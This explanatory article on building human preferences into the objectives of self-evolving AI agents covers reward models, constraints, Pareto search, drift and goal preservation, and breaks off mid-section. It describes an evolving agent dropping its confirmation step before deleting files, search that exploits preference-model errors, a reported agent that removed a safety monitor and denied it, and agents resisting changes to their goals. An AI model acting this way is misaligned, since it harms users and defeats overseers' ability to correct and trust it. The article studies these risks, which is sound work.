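# Building human preferences into the objectives of self-evolving agents

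## What is a self-evolving agent, and where does its objective sit?

A self-evolving agent is an AI agent that makes lasting changes to its own weights, instructions, memory, tools or code based on experience, and keeps the changes that score well on some measure. The idea is older than the working systems. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Today's agents instead try a change and measure the result.

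Somebody has to choose the measure, and it seldom covers everything people care about. An agent that evolves to pass more software tests may become more careless with its users' files, even without an attack. Researchers call this kind of harm misevolution and have produced it in experiments. One proposed remedy is to write human preferences into the agent's objective so that they survive each round of change. An objective is the quantity that the agent, or the process changing it, is set up to increase. A self-evolving agent has several objectives, and whether the remedy can work depends a good deal on which one the preferences are written into.

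### The parts that can change

An agent receives observations, chooses actions and carries them out, usually over many steps. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text and whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The rest of the agent, called the harness, consists of standing instructions, a memory, tools, and the control code that connects them. For example, when the model outputs a command to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command and returns the result to the model as its next observation.

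Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put this into symbols. For an agent built on a single model, their definition comes to

$$\Pi = (\Gamma, \psi, C, W)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the architecture that determines the flow of control, $\psi$ the language model, $C$ its context (the prompt and the memory) and $W$ its tools. The weights belong to $\psi$; the other parts make up the harness. When the agent has worked on task $j$, it has a trajectory $\tau_j$, which is the record of what it observed and did, and some feedback $r_j$. A strategy $f$ then turns the present agent into its successor:

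$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

The strategy $f$ is the procedure that makes the changes. It might be a training script, a search program, or the agent's own model prompted to suggest edits. It deserves separate attention from the weights and harness because a change to $f$ affects every later change. A change to the harness is usually text that a person can read and undo, but a change to the weights shifts a very large number of values, and no one can tell from those values what the agent will now do differently.

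Gao and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if its updates depend on its own experience and permanently change its later behaviour, and if it has some means of exploring or starting to learn by itself. A chatbot that follows a correction until the end of the conversation doesn't qualify because the change isn't permanent. A model that engineers retrain every quarter on data they chose doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't learn from its own experience or have a way to explore or start learning by itself. The boundary is loose, and they also include early forms that still rely on people, which they call proto-evolution.

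### One turn of the loop

Suppose an assistant organizes a user's folders. Its harness contains a script that finds duplicate files and deletes the extra copies, and the assistant may edit this script.

The cycle begins with the log of past work, which shows that the script is slow on large folders because it compares every pair of files in full. The model reads the log and proposes comparing file sizes first and opening files only when their sizes match. The loop then tests the edited script on copies of fifty sample folders, so mistakes do no harm. Each version's selection score is the number of folders it tidies correctly within one minute. The old script scores 41 and the new one 46, so the loop keeps the new script and builds the next proposal on it. If the new script had scored 38, the loop would have discarded it. The sequence of versions leading to the present one is called the lineage.

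In a later cycle, the script asks the user for confirmation before it deletes anything. No user is present during the tests, so the script waits ten seconds after each question before moving on, and a few folders run over the one-minute limit. A candidate without the question tidies 49 folders out of 50, and the loop keeps it. Nobody told the assistant to stop asking, but the score didn't include the user's wish to be asked. The edit doesn't look hostile, and a hurried reviewer might well approve it as an optimisation.

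Gao and colleagues' general statement of the aim has the same gap. The designer looks for the strategy $f$ that makes the total utility over a series of tasks as large as possible:

$$\max_f \sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j)$$

Here $U$ scores the agent's performance on task $\mathcal{T}_j$ and may combine task feedback with accuracy, completion time or robustness. It includes human preferences only if someone adds them.

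### How far self-improvement has come

Getting better at tidying folders does not make the file assistant better at proposing edits. Improvement at proposing edits is what turns self-evolution into recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, defines recursive self-improvement on its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page as a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. This compounding distinguishes it from routine AI development. Engineers who use an AI tool to write training code are doing routine work, which becomes recursive when the resulting model makes the next improvement and that improvement contributes to the one after it. The line is hard to place in practice. *Drawing the Line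 on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Jackson wrote for the institute, addresses this problem. The institute also finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

The *Technical primer* of November 2026 from Britain's AI Security Institute calls the growing delegation of research to AI systems "AI R&D automation" and defines recursive self-improvement as full automation, with no human intervention needed. A company whose agents do most of the work on each new model while people choose the direction might already qualify under the American definition, but would not under the British one.

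Nobody has reached full automation. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Its agents' abilities are uneven. They finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, yet fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

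The best outside assessment of how AI affects the pace of research comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

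Published research shows more modest results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, which means improving $f$ in the notation above. Studies have not yet established that self-improvement can reliably accelerate. This is only limited reassurance about human preferences, because an agent can drop a confirmation step without getting better at improving itself.

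### Rewards, preference models and distance

Before an agent starts to evolve, its developer has usually trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. When the task is arithmetic, a program can check the answer and issue the reward. For qualities no program can check, such as whether an answer was considerate, developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict what people would think of the answer.

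The raw material is pairwise choice. A person sees two answers to the same request, A and B, and picks the better one. The preference model gives each answer a number, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, converts the numbers into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

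If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If answer A is one point ahead, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A is two points ahead, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The finished preference model can then assign rewards to millions of answers that no person will ever see.

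The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the predictions. The scores therefore rank answers to a request, but no particular value means "acceptable". If both candidates delete files without asking, one of them still scores higher. Forbidding an action outright requires a cut-off set by some other means.

A preference model is also a guess from limited data, and a model that trains hard against it will find the places where the guess is wrong. Developers therefore often charge the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a request $x$, let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be the probability that the old model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y|x)$ the probability under the new one. Then

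$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y|x) \, \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the old one. Training then aims for a high average of $r - \beta D_{KL}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old model.

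KL divergence measures how much a model's behavior has changed, not whether the change is good. If the old model opens half its replies with a greeting and the new one opens 90% of them that way, the divergence is about 0.37 on every request. Suppose instead that the new model behaves as before except on one request in a thousand, where the chance that it deletes a folder unasked has gone from 1% to 99%. The divergence is about 4.5 on that request, but only 0.0045 averaged over all thousand. The average divergence is therefore about eighty times larger for the change in greetings than for the change in folder deletion.

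KL divergence also measures changes only to the model. The file assistant stopped asking for confirmation because a script was edited. The model's answers to any given input stayed the same, so its KL divergence from the earlier version was zero.

### Four things called the objective

Ask the builders of the file assistant what its objective is and they could give four different answers, all of them true.

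One candidate for the objective is the training reward. Suppose the people who compared answers preferred those in which the assistant asked before deleting anything. Training on the reward then adjusted the weights to make such answers more likely. But nobody computes the reward when the assistant edits its script months later, and those people were judging answers rather than scripts.

They could point to the selection score, the count out of fifty. It covers more, since it applies to every candidate, whichever part of the agent has changed. But it reflects only what the tests measure, which here was speed and correct tidying.

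Human preferences can also appear in the written instructions, for example as "Ask before deleting a file." This instruction works only if the model reads it and acts on it, so it won't stop a script from deleting files. The instructions are part of the harness, so an agent allowed to edit its harness might remove this one while shortening them.

The goals that the model has actually learned, meaning its stable tendencies to bring about some outcomes and avoid others, are the hardest to inspect. Training favours whatever tendency earned reward on the training examples, and different tendencies may have earned the same reward. For example, a model may have learned to get consent before destroying things, or it may have learned to ask whenever a conversation resembles the ones in training. Both tendencies produce the same behaviour until the assistant runs at night with no conversation. How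 well the word "goal" fits a language model is disputed, but the practical difficulty remains whatever we call these tendencies.

A preference moves from one of these places to another only if some process transfers it. Training transfers the reward into the learned goals, but imperfectly. A builder can incorporate a written instruction into the selection score by adding a test that fails any script that deletes without asking. If the model writes its own edits, its learned goals will influence them.

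That last route is weaker than it looks, because the loop can select the rare proposals that ignore the user's preference. Suppose a model respects the user's wish in 99 proposals out of 100. If the loop tests 100 independent proposals, the chance that at least one leaves out the question is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If leaving it out raises the score, the loop will tend to keep that version, so the preference can be lost even when the model is well trained.

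### The proposal

*Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026), a survey of robotics and related fields, covers AI that acts through a physical body. It distinguishes adaptation, which adjusts a given system's behaviour, from self-evolution, which changes the system itself, including its memory, its model and eventually its hardware. The survey argues that alignment with people should be "embedded into self-evolution rather than treated as an external constraint". It calls for human oversight, preference constraints (requirements drawn from what people want or forbid, which changes to the agent must respect) and human approval of high-risk changes. It adds that in safety-critical uses, changes to the agent's task objectives, model structure or body should require stronger verification and a person's authorisation.

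The distinction gives a reason for the proposal that Feng and colleagues do not state explicitly. A safeguard added from outside is designed for the system as it exists at the time, but a self-evolving agent will change. Still, a person's approval is also a check from outside the agent, so "embedded" must mean built into the process of change, not left to the agent's own judgement.

They also describe how an update should take place. The agent looks for the software and hardware changes that maximise

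$$J - \lambda_S C_S - \lambda_H C_H$$

where $J$ is expected performance, $C_S$ and $C_H$ are the costs of changing software and hardware, and the two $\lambda$s weight those costs. The search has limits: risk must stay below a ceiling $\epsilon$, total cost must stay within a budget, and the hardware must stay within a safe set. A verifier checks the limits before the agent adopts the change. No term in this scheme stands for human preferences as such. The user's wish to be asked could enter $J$ as a deduction, in which case a large enough gain in performance would buy it off. It could also join the limits, and then no gain would. Feng and colleagues leave that choice open.

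A further difficulty is that the agent adjusts its goals as circumstances change and revises the criteria by which it evaluates itself, and these are among the places where one would embed a preference. The paper acknowledges goal drift as a bottleneck, along with the lack of stable constraints on when an agent may switch or invent tasks. It presents the scheme as a vision. Existing systems realise parts of it, but none runs the full loop of software and hardware together, and the paper reports no experiment on embedding preferences.

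## How can human preferences be written into an objective?

Feng and colleagues leave open whether a user's wish should be treated as a deduction from the score or as a limit, and that choice can determine which version of an agent is kept. Let $s$ be the share of test tasks the agent completes and $v$ the violation rate, the share in which it does something people have forbidden. Suppose the file assistant's loop has to choose between two edits to its clean-up script. With edit A, the assistant completes 70% of the tasks and never deletes a file without asking ($s = 0.70$, $v = 0$). With edit B, it completes 80% of the tasks but deletes something without asking in 5% of the tasks ($s = 0.80$, $v = 0.05$).

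A builder can penalize the rate at which an agent violates a preference, cap that rate, minimize it before pursuing other goals, or treat it as a separate objective and leave the trade-off open. The builder can also state the preference in words and let a model weigh it against other goals. All of these methods need some record of what people want.

### Choices, labels and rules

Pairwise choices are easy to collect but don't show whether either option is acceptable. A safety label does, because it is a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer or stretch of behaviour. Written rules can cover cases nobody has seen yet, but someone has to interpret them.

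*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined safety labels with preference rankings. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a preference model as the reward in training. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each request twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer ranks highest for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks highest for harmlessness.

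The helpfulness ranking trained a reward model, $R$. The harmlessness ranking and the labels trained a cost model, $C$, in which a higher number means more harm. To give the cost a meaningful zero, Dai and colleagues imagined an answer lying exactly on the border between safe and harmful and set its cost to 0. A "harmful" label then works like one more pairwise choice, in which the labelled answer is worse than the border answer. By the Bradley-Terry formula,

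$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C}}$$

so an answer with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being harmful, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance.

### A price on violations

The simplest way to use such a cost is to subtract it. The selection score becomes

$$s - \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Edit A scores 0.70 whatever the weight, and edit B scores $0.80 - 0.05\lambda$. The two tie at $\lambda = 2$. Below that B wins, and above it A wins. With more than one preference to respect, the builder subtracts a separate weighted term for each.

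The weight $\lambda$ sets how much added success offsets a violation, so the loop will accept any edit whose gain in success outweighs its penalty for violations. Raising the weight lowers the violation rate that a given gain can offset, but not to zero. At $\lambda = 100$, the loop can still accept an edit that gains ten percentage points of success but deletes files unasked in just under one task in a thousand, which means nearly a thousand deletions for an assistant handling a million tasks. The same weight also permits more violations when there is more success to gain. At $\lambda = 3$, a weak early version that could go from 30% to 90% success would score higher after the change with any violation rate below 20%.

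### A limit, and a penalty that adjusts itself

A hard constraint takes violations out of the trade:

$$\max s \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le d$$

With the cap $d$ at 0.01, edit B is rejected, and would be even if it completed every task. But violations up to the cap don't count against an edit. An edit with $s = 0.71$ and $v = 0.01$ beats edit A, so if violations help with the tasks, the loop will tend to push $v$ up to the cap.

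A cap also lets through whatever the tests miss. Edit B has about an 8% chance of completing 50 test tasks without a violation ($0.95^{50}$). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01, a builder needs 299 tasks in a row with no violation.

When the loop compares finished candidates, a program can simply discard B. Training a model's weights is harder because the procedure moves in small steps and needs one number to increase. The standard solution is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty and lets the weight move:

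$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max \; \big[\, s - \lambda (v - d) \,\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ is now called the Lagrange multiplier. After each round, the procedure adds to it a small multiple $\eta$ of the amount by which violations exceeded the cap, or subtracts if they fell short, and never lets it go below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0, \; \lambda + \eta (v - d)\big)$$

With $\eta = 10$ and no initial penalty, edit B wins the first round, and $\lambda$ rises by 0.4 because B's violation rate is 0.04 over the cap. B keeps winning until $\lambda$ reaches about 2. Then A wins, and because A is 0.01 under the cap, $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 a round until B wins again. After that, $\lambda$ stays near 2 and the procedure picks B in about one round in five. The average violation rate is then 0.01, so the cap holds on average even though the procedure regularly picks an edit that breaks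 it.

Dai and colleagues deliberately made a similar concession. They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but found that reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so they capped the average cost at zero instead. Very safe answers can therefore offset a harmful one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 9 average −0.9, which satisfies the cap.

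Even so, the method worked well in tests by Dai and colleagues. They put Alpaca-7B, a small language model, through three rounds of training, and the share of its answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because from the second round on researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that succeeded to the training set. To better isolate the multiplier's effect, they also trained with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The three highest and two lowest sacrificed one goal for the other, and GPT-4 judged even the results from the middle values, 1 and 2, to be worse than those from the self-adjusting multiplier.

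Later work has tried to tighten the constraint or do without the multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its limit, and proposes a method that requires the limit to hold with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. For the two edits, any fixed weight above 2 picks the same winner as the cap, but a builder who hasn't yet seen the candidates can't know that the weight must be above 2.

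*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a self-adjusting weight but keeps it between zero and a set maximum. Once the weight reaches the maximum, it acts as a fixed penalty, and with a maximum of 1.5 edit B would win every time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. In a self-evolving agent, the code for this would be part of the harness, where the agent might be able to edit it.

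Errors matter more when an agent takes many steps, because a small mistake in the learned cost can recur at each one. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore skip the reward and cost models. Their method, PreSa, trains simulated robots and vehicles directly on pairwise choices between short stretches of behaviour and on a safe-or-unsafe label for each stretch. It looks for the behaviour that best explains the choices, subject to

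$$\text{average of } P(\text{correct safety label}) \ge \delta$$

where a behaviour counts as labelling a stretch "safe" to the extent that it makes that stretch more likely than usual. Gong and colleagues first state this requirement for every stretch and then, like Dai and colleagues, settle for the average.

The threshold $\delta$ adjusts how safely the agent behaves. On a task in which a simulated drone flies in circles, raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where anything under 1 counts as safe, and lowered the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54. Adjusting the threshold isn't always enough. On SafetyGym, a set of simulated robot tasks, PreSa's average cost was 0.78, but its cost stayed above 1 on three of the ten tasks for which Gong and colleagues list results. They also tested PreSa on simulated driving with feedback from real people, who judged 85% of its drives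 safe, compared with 77% for training on a single overall preference with no separate safety label, and 63% for a version of Safe RLHF. These percentages are based on about thirty drives per method and task, so the eight-point gap between PreSa and single-preference training amounts to two or three drives in each task.

### Safety first, then success

A strict priority order compares violations first and looks at success only to break a tie. Edit $x$ beats edit $y$ if

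$$v_x < v_y, \quad \text{or} \quad v_x = v_y \;\text{ and }\; s_x > s_y$$

Edit A wins, and would win no matter how high B's success rate was. The rule makes success nearly irrelevant, because success counts only when violation rates tie exactly, and measured rates rarely do. An edit with a violation rate of 0.0100 and 20% success beats one with 0.0101 and 90%, so noise in the tests would decide many comparisons.

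The obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this creates a loop. Suppose violation rates that differ by up to 0.01 count as tied, and add two edits, C with $s = 0.75$ and $v = 0.008$, and D with $s = 0.80$ and $v = 0.016$. C ties with A on violations and beats it on success, and D beats C in the same way. But D's violation rate is 0.016 higher than A's, so A beats D. A process that only compares each candidate with the current version could therefore move from A to C to D, even though it would reject a direct move from A to D. Using a fixed pass mark for violations as the first criterion avoids the loop and is equivalent to a hard constraint.

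### Keeping every trade-off

Some builders would rather not decide in advance how much success a violation is worth. Edit $x$ dominates edit $y$ if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one:

$$s_x \ge s_y, \quad v_x \le v_y, \quad \text{with at least one strict}$$

The edits that no other edit dominates form the Pareto frontier. Edits A and B are both on it, because B completes more tasks and A breaks fewer rules. An edit with $s = 0.65$ and $v = 0.02$ is not, because A completes more tasks and breaks fewer rules. However, an edit that completes more tasks than any other stays on the frontier no matter how many rules it breaks. Somebody still has to choose from the frontier, and if the loop builds new versions from every edit on it, some will be based on B.

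In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran this kind of search on a language model. They froze the weights of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and evolved adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour. The adapters did not propose their own changes, so this isn't a self-evolving agent, but a loop that evolves such an agent could use the same selection step.

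Each of 50 generations had 32 adapters, and every adapter in a generation answered the same 256 prompts. A preference model scored the answers for helpfulness. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, scored them for harmlessness, and 100 questions from the TruthfulQA test measured honesty. To choose parents, the program drew adapters in pairs and picked the one nearer the frontier or, if they were equally near, the one with fewer close neighbours, which keeps the population spread out. Random changes to the parents' weights produced the next generation. An archive, a grid of $10 \times 10 \times 10$ cells covering the three scores, kept an undominated adapter from each region. About 30% of the new adapters also had their weights blended with those of an adapter from the archive.

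The main gain was in variety. Guo and colleagues sorted prompts into 50 groups and counted the groups on which accuracy passed 60%. EvoPref covered 82.5% of them, against 70.0% for ORPO, a common method that trains one model directly on preference pairs. The share of prompts that drew near-identical, template-like answers fell from 20.6% to 11.0%. These figures are medians over 30 runs with equal computing time. EvoPref returns a collection of adapters and ORPO a single model, which might account for some of the difference. But when Guo and colleagues removed the search's preference for uncrowded regions and kept the population, coverage dropped to 70.0%, so that preference seems to matter.

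Quality barely changed, at 75.5% against 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements. The share of safe answers to 500 hostile prompts rose from 89.7% to 91.2%, and to 93.8% for the adapter chosen for safety. Llama Guard 3 judged those answers too, so the adapters may partly have learned to satisfy that classifier, and no people rated the results. The safest adapter scored 91.2% on HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts that the search hadn't used, against 86.4% for ORPO, which suggests that some of the gain is real.

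The archive kept an average of 187 adapters on the frontier, and about a third of them were strong on helpfulness but scored only 0.75 to 0.85 on harmlessness. These adapters are useful to a developer who wants a range to choose from, but a self-evolving agent would keep using them to build new versions.

### Writing the preference down

The remaining method is to state the preference in words, $P$, and rely on a model to apply it. A builder can put the words in the model's instructions, so that the chance of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ becomes $\pi(y \,|\, P, x)$. Or a second model can grade answers against the text, and training then aims for a high average of

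$$J(x, y; P) - \beta D_{KL}$$

where $J$ is the grade and the last term is the usual KL penalty.

A grader given only the rule "Ask before deleting a file" would choose edit A over edit B. If the text also tells the assistant to get the job done, the grader has to weigh the two instructions against each other. The text doesn't specify that weighting, so it can't rank the edits by itself. Assistants also follow rules to varying degrees. One that has the rule in its instructions and obeys it 95% of the time has the same violation rate as edit B.

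OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is the most prominent current case. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the Spec around underlying values so that models can use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Few people would object to any of these values, but they often conflict, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

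The document also contains a partial priority order. Root-level instructions come only from the Spec, and nothing else can override them. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context can override guidelines. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with few firm limits.

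Some of the changes directly affect the file assistant. Mowshowitz reports that the principle of controlling and communicating side effects has moved from root level to user level, so users can now switch it off. Under a root-level rule, the model must treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. A new note bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegation or indirect action. Writing a script that deletes files unasked seems to fall under that note, although the Spec governs only the model that proposes the edit, not the loop that selects it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

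### What the limit is measured against

All of these rules compare candidates at one moment, but a lineage goes on for many generations. A builder who can't say what violation rate is acceptable may settle for a relative rule, under which a new version can be at most one point worse than its parent, the version it was made from:

$$v_t \le v_{t-1} + 0.01$$

Start from edit A, with no violations. The rule bars edit B as the next step because it is five points worse. But if each extra point of violations brings a little more success, the lineage can reach B's rate in five generations, and after 20 generations the rule permits a violation rate of 20%. The loop approved every step, and a reviewer who saw only one step at a time would have found nothing alarming. A rule measured against the first version, the founder, doesn't add up in this way:

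$$v_t \le v_0 + 0.01$$

After 20 generations, or 2,000, the rate can be at most 1%.

A penalty on KL divergence from the original model continues to limit how far the agent can drift as training goes on. But if the builder makes the latest model the new reference after each round, the penalty limits only the change within that round, and small changes can add up without limit over many rounds.

Measuring against the founder has drawbacks. It doesn't protect improvements. If the founder violated the rule in 5% of tasks and a later version never did, the limit would still allow a return to 6%. Measuring against the best version so far would prevent this. Whenever the tests change, somebody also has to run the founder through the new ones to keep the comparison valid. And a limit tied to the first version preserves that version's faults, which is a problem if people change their minds about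 what they want. An absolute cap such as $v \le 0.01$ can't drift because it doesn't depend on an earlier version, but somebody has to choose the number.

### When people disagree

The formulas above use the same $v$ and $r$ for everyone, but people disagree about which answers are better. When Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers a single question about which answer was better overall, they agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement to 69.00% and 66.53%. Some of the disagreement therefore came from combining the two questions, but most of it remained after they were separated.

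A preference model combines users' choices into a single score for each behavior. Suppose 60% of users want the assistant to ask before deleting and 40% find the questions annoying. The Bradley-Terry formula scores asking about 0.4 points higher. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version will then choose the one that always asks, just as it would if every user had wanted that. The score also doesn't reflect whether the 60% felt mildly and the 40% strongly, or the reverse, because a pairwise choice records only which option someone preferred.

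Sometimes a group's combined preferences don't form a ranking. Suppose an agent could always ask, ask only about large files, or never ask. Three groups of equal size might rank these designs so that two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent this cycle and gives all three designs the same score, as it would if people had no preference among them.

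Limits and written rules have the same problem. A violation rate of 1% might mean that every user loses a file occasionally, or that one user in a hundred loses files all the time. Whoever drafts a written rule settles the disagreement. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company has asked members of the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. A frontier at least keeps versions that suit different people, provided the builder then offers a choice among them.

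### Why hard selection finds the errors

A learned preference model would be a risky judge even if everyone agreed. Write each candidate's score as its true quality plus an error:

$$r = q + e$$

The loop keeps the candidate with the highest $r$, which may be high because the candidate is good or because it is overrated. If quality and error follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 candidates will score about 3.5 on average, and half of that will be error. With 10,000 candidates, the average error in the winner's score grows from about 1.8 to 2.7. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for the damage caused by selecting too strongly for a high $r$.

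In that example the winner's true quality still rises with the number of candidates, because large errors are as rare as large gains in quality. But real preference models can have blind spots, where the error is enormous. Suppose one edit in a thousand is bad but gets a very high score from the model, perhaps because its log is full of polite phrases about the user's wishes. Such an edit has a 2% chance of appearing in a search over 20 candidates. In a search over 5,000 the chance is over 99%, and the loop will keep the edit, so more search makes the agent worse while raising its score.

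Learned reward and cost models make many errors that an agent could exploit. The reward model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all their rounds matched the human label in 73.95% of pairs, and the cost model in 70.44%. Some of the misses reflect disagreement among the people who labeled the pairs. On the simpler question of whether an answer was safe or harmful, the cost model was right 85.83% of the time.

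A penalty on KL divergence slows over-optimisation during training, but not over-optimisation through edits to the harness. For a self-evolving agent, collecting new human judgements as the agent changes is more useful. In each round, Dai and colleagues collected new answers from the current model, had people label them, and trained new reward and cost models on the labels. An answer that one round's models wrongly scored well could therefore become a training example for the next round's models. EvoPref, by contrast, used the same judges for all 50 generations.

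## Would a perfectly rational agent keep the objective it was given?

In the file assistant, a loop outside the model decides which edits to keep. A more capable agent might judge changes to itself, and a preference's survival would then depend on how the agent judges them. Theorists have mostly studied an ideal case, in which the agent always takes the best action by its own objective and knows what every change to itself would do. They call the objective a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events. Such an agent will keep its utility function, even without a rule against changing it, if it judges changes in the right way. Two easy design mistakes are enough to remove that guarantee.

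### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification, whatever their goals were. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its present goal.
2. Modifying itself is one of these actions, and it affects everything the agent does afterwards.
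3. An agent with a different goal will usually do less for the present one.
4. Judged by the present goal, a change of goal is therefore usually a bad action, and the agent avoids it.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the paper, describes an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent then works against everything it used to want, so a book-loving agent that foresees this will refuse the change. Omohundro also expects agents to write their goals down explicitly, because an improvement to the code could easily damage a goal that is only implicit in it.

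The third premise is qualified by "usually", and Omohundro names three exceptions in which changing the utility function serves the agent's present goal. First, the function might refer to its own stored form, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. The agent would then do best to overwrite it. Second, a very large utility function might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is deterrence. An agent in a conflict might make itself want revenge even when taking it would harm the agent, and let its opponents see the change, because a credible threat keeps them from attacking.

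### A machine that waits for proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already built goal preservation into a design. A Gödel machine runs one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs about the machine's own code. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever it knows about its environment, and its utility function. A typical utility function is the expected sum of future rewards:

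$$u = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\Big]$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$ and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. When the search program finds a possible rewrite of the code, it tries to prove that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the code and go on searching})$$

The machine carries out the rewrite only when it has this proof. The proof has to show that making the rewrite now is worth more than continuing to search, since searching might turn up a better one. It also has to take into account the later rewrites that this one makes possible. The machine may also rewrite its utility function, which is part of the code, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one.

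This caution makes the machine pass up some real improvements. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a rewrite is useful can be one of them. The machine then stays as it is. The loops that run today's agents have to return a verdict on each candidate without a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models the gate that gives this verdict, which could be a preference model or a set of tests, as a function $V(p, q)$ that equals 1 if the gate approves replacing agent $p$ with agent $q$. The paper constructs candidates designed to defeat the gate, using Kleene's recursion theorem, a result from the 1930s that guarantees there are programs that can use their own description. The classic construction of this kind is a program that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of what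 the test predicted.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, dropped the search for proofs and assumed an agent that can work out expected values exactly. After a history $h$, the agent's policy $\pi$ returns both an action $a$ and the policy to use next:

$$\pi(h) = \langle a, \pi' \rangle$$

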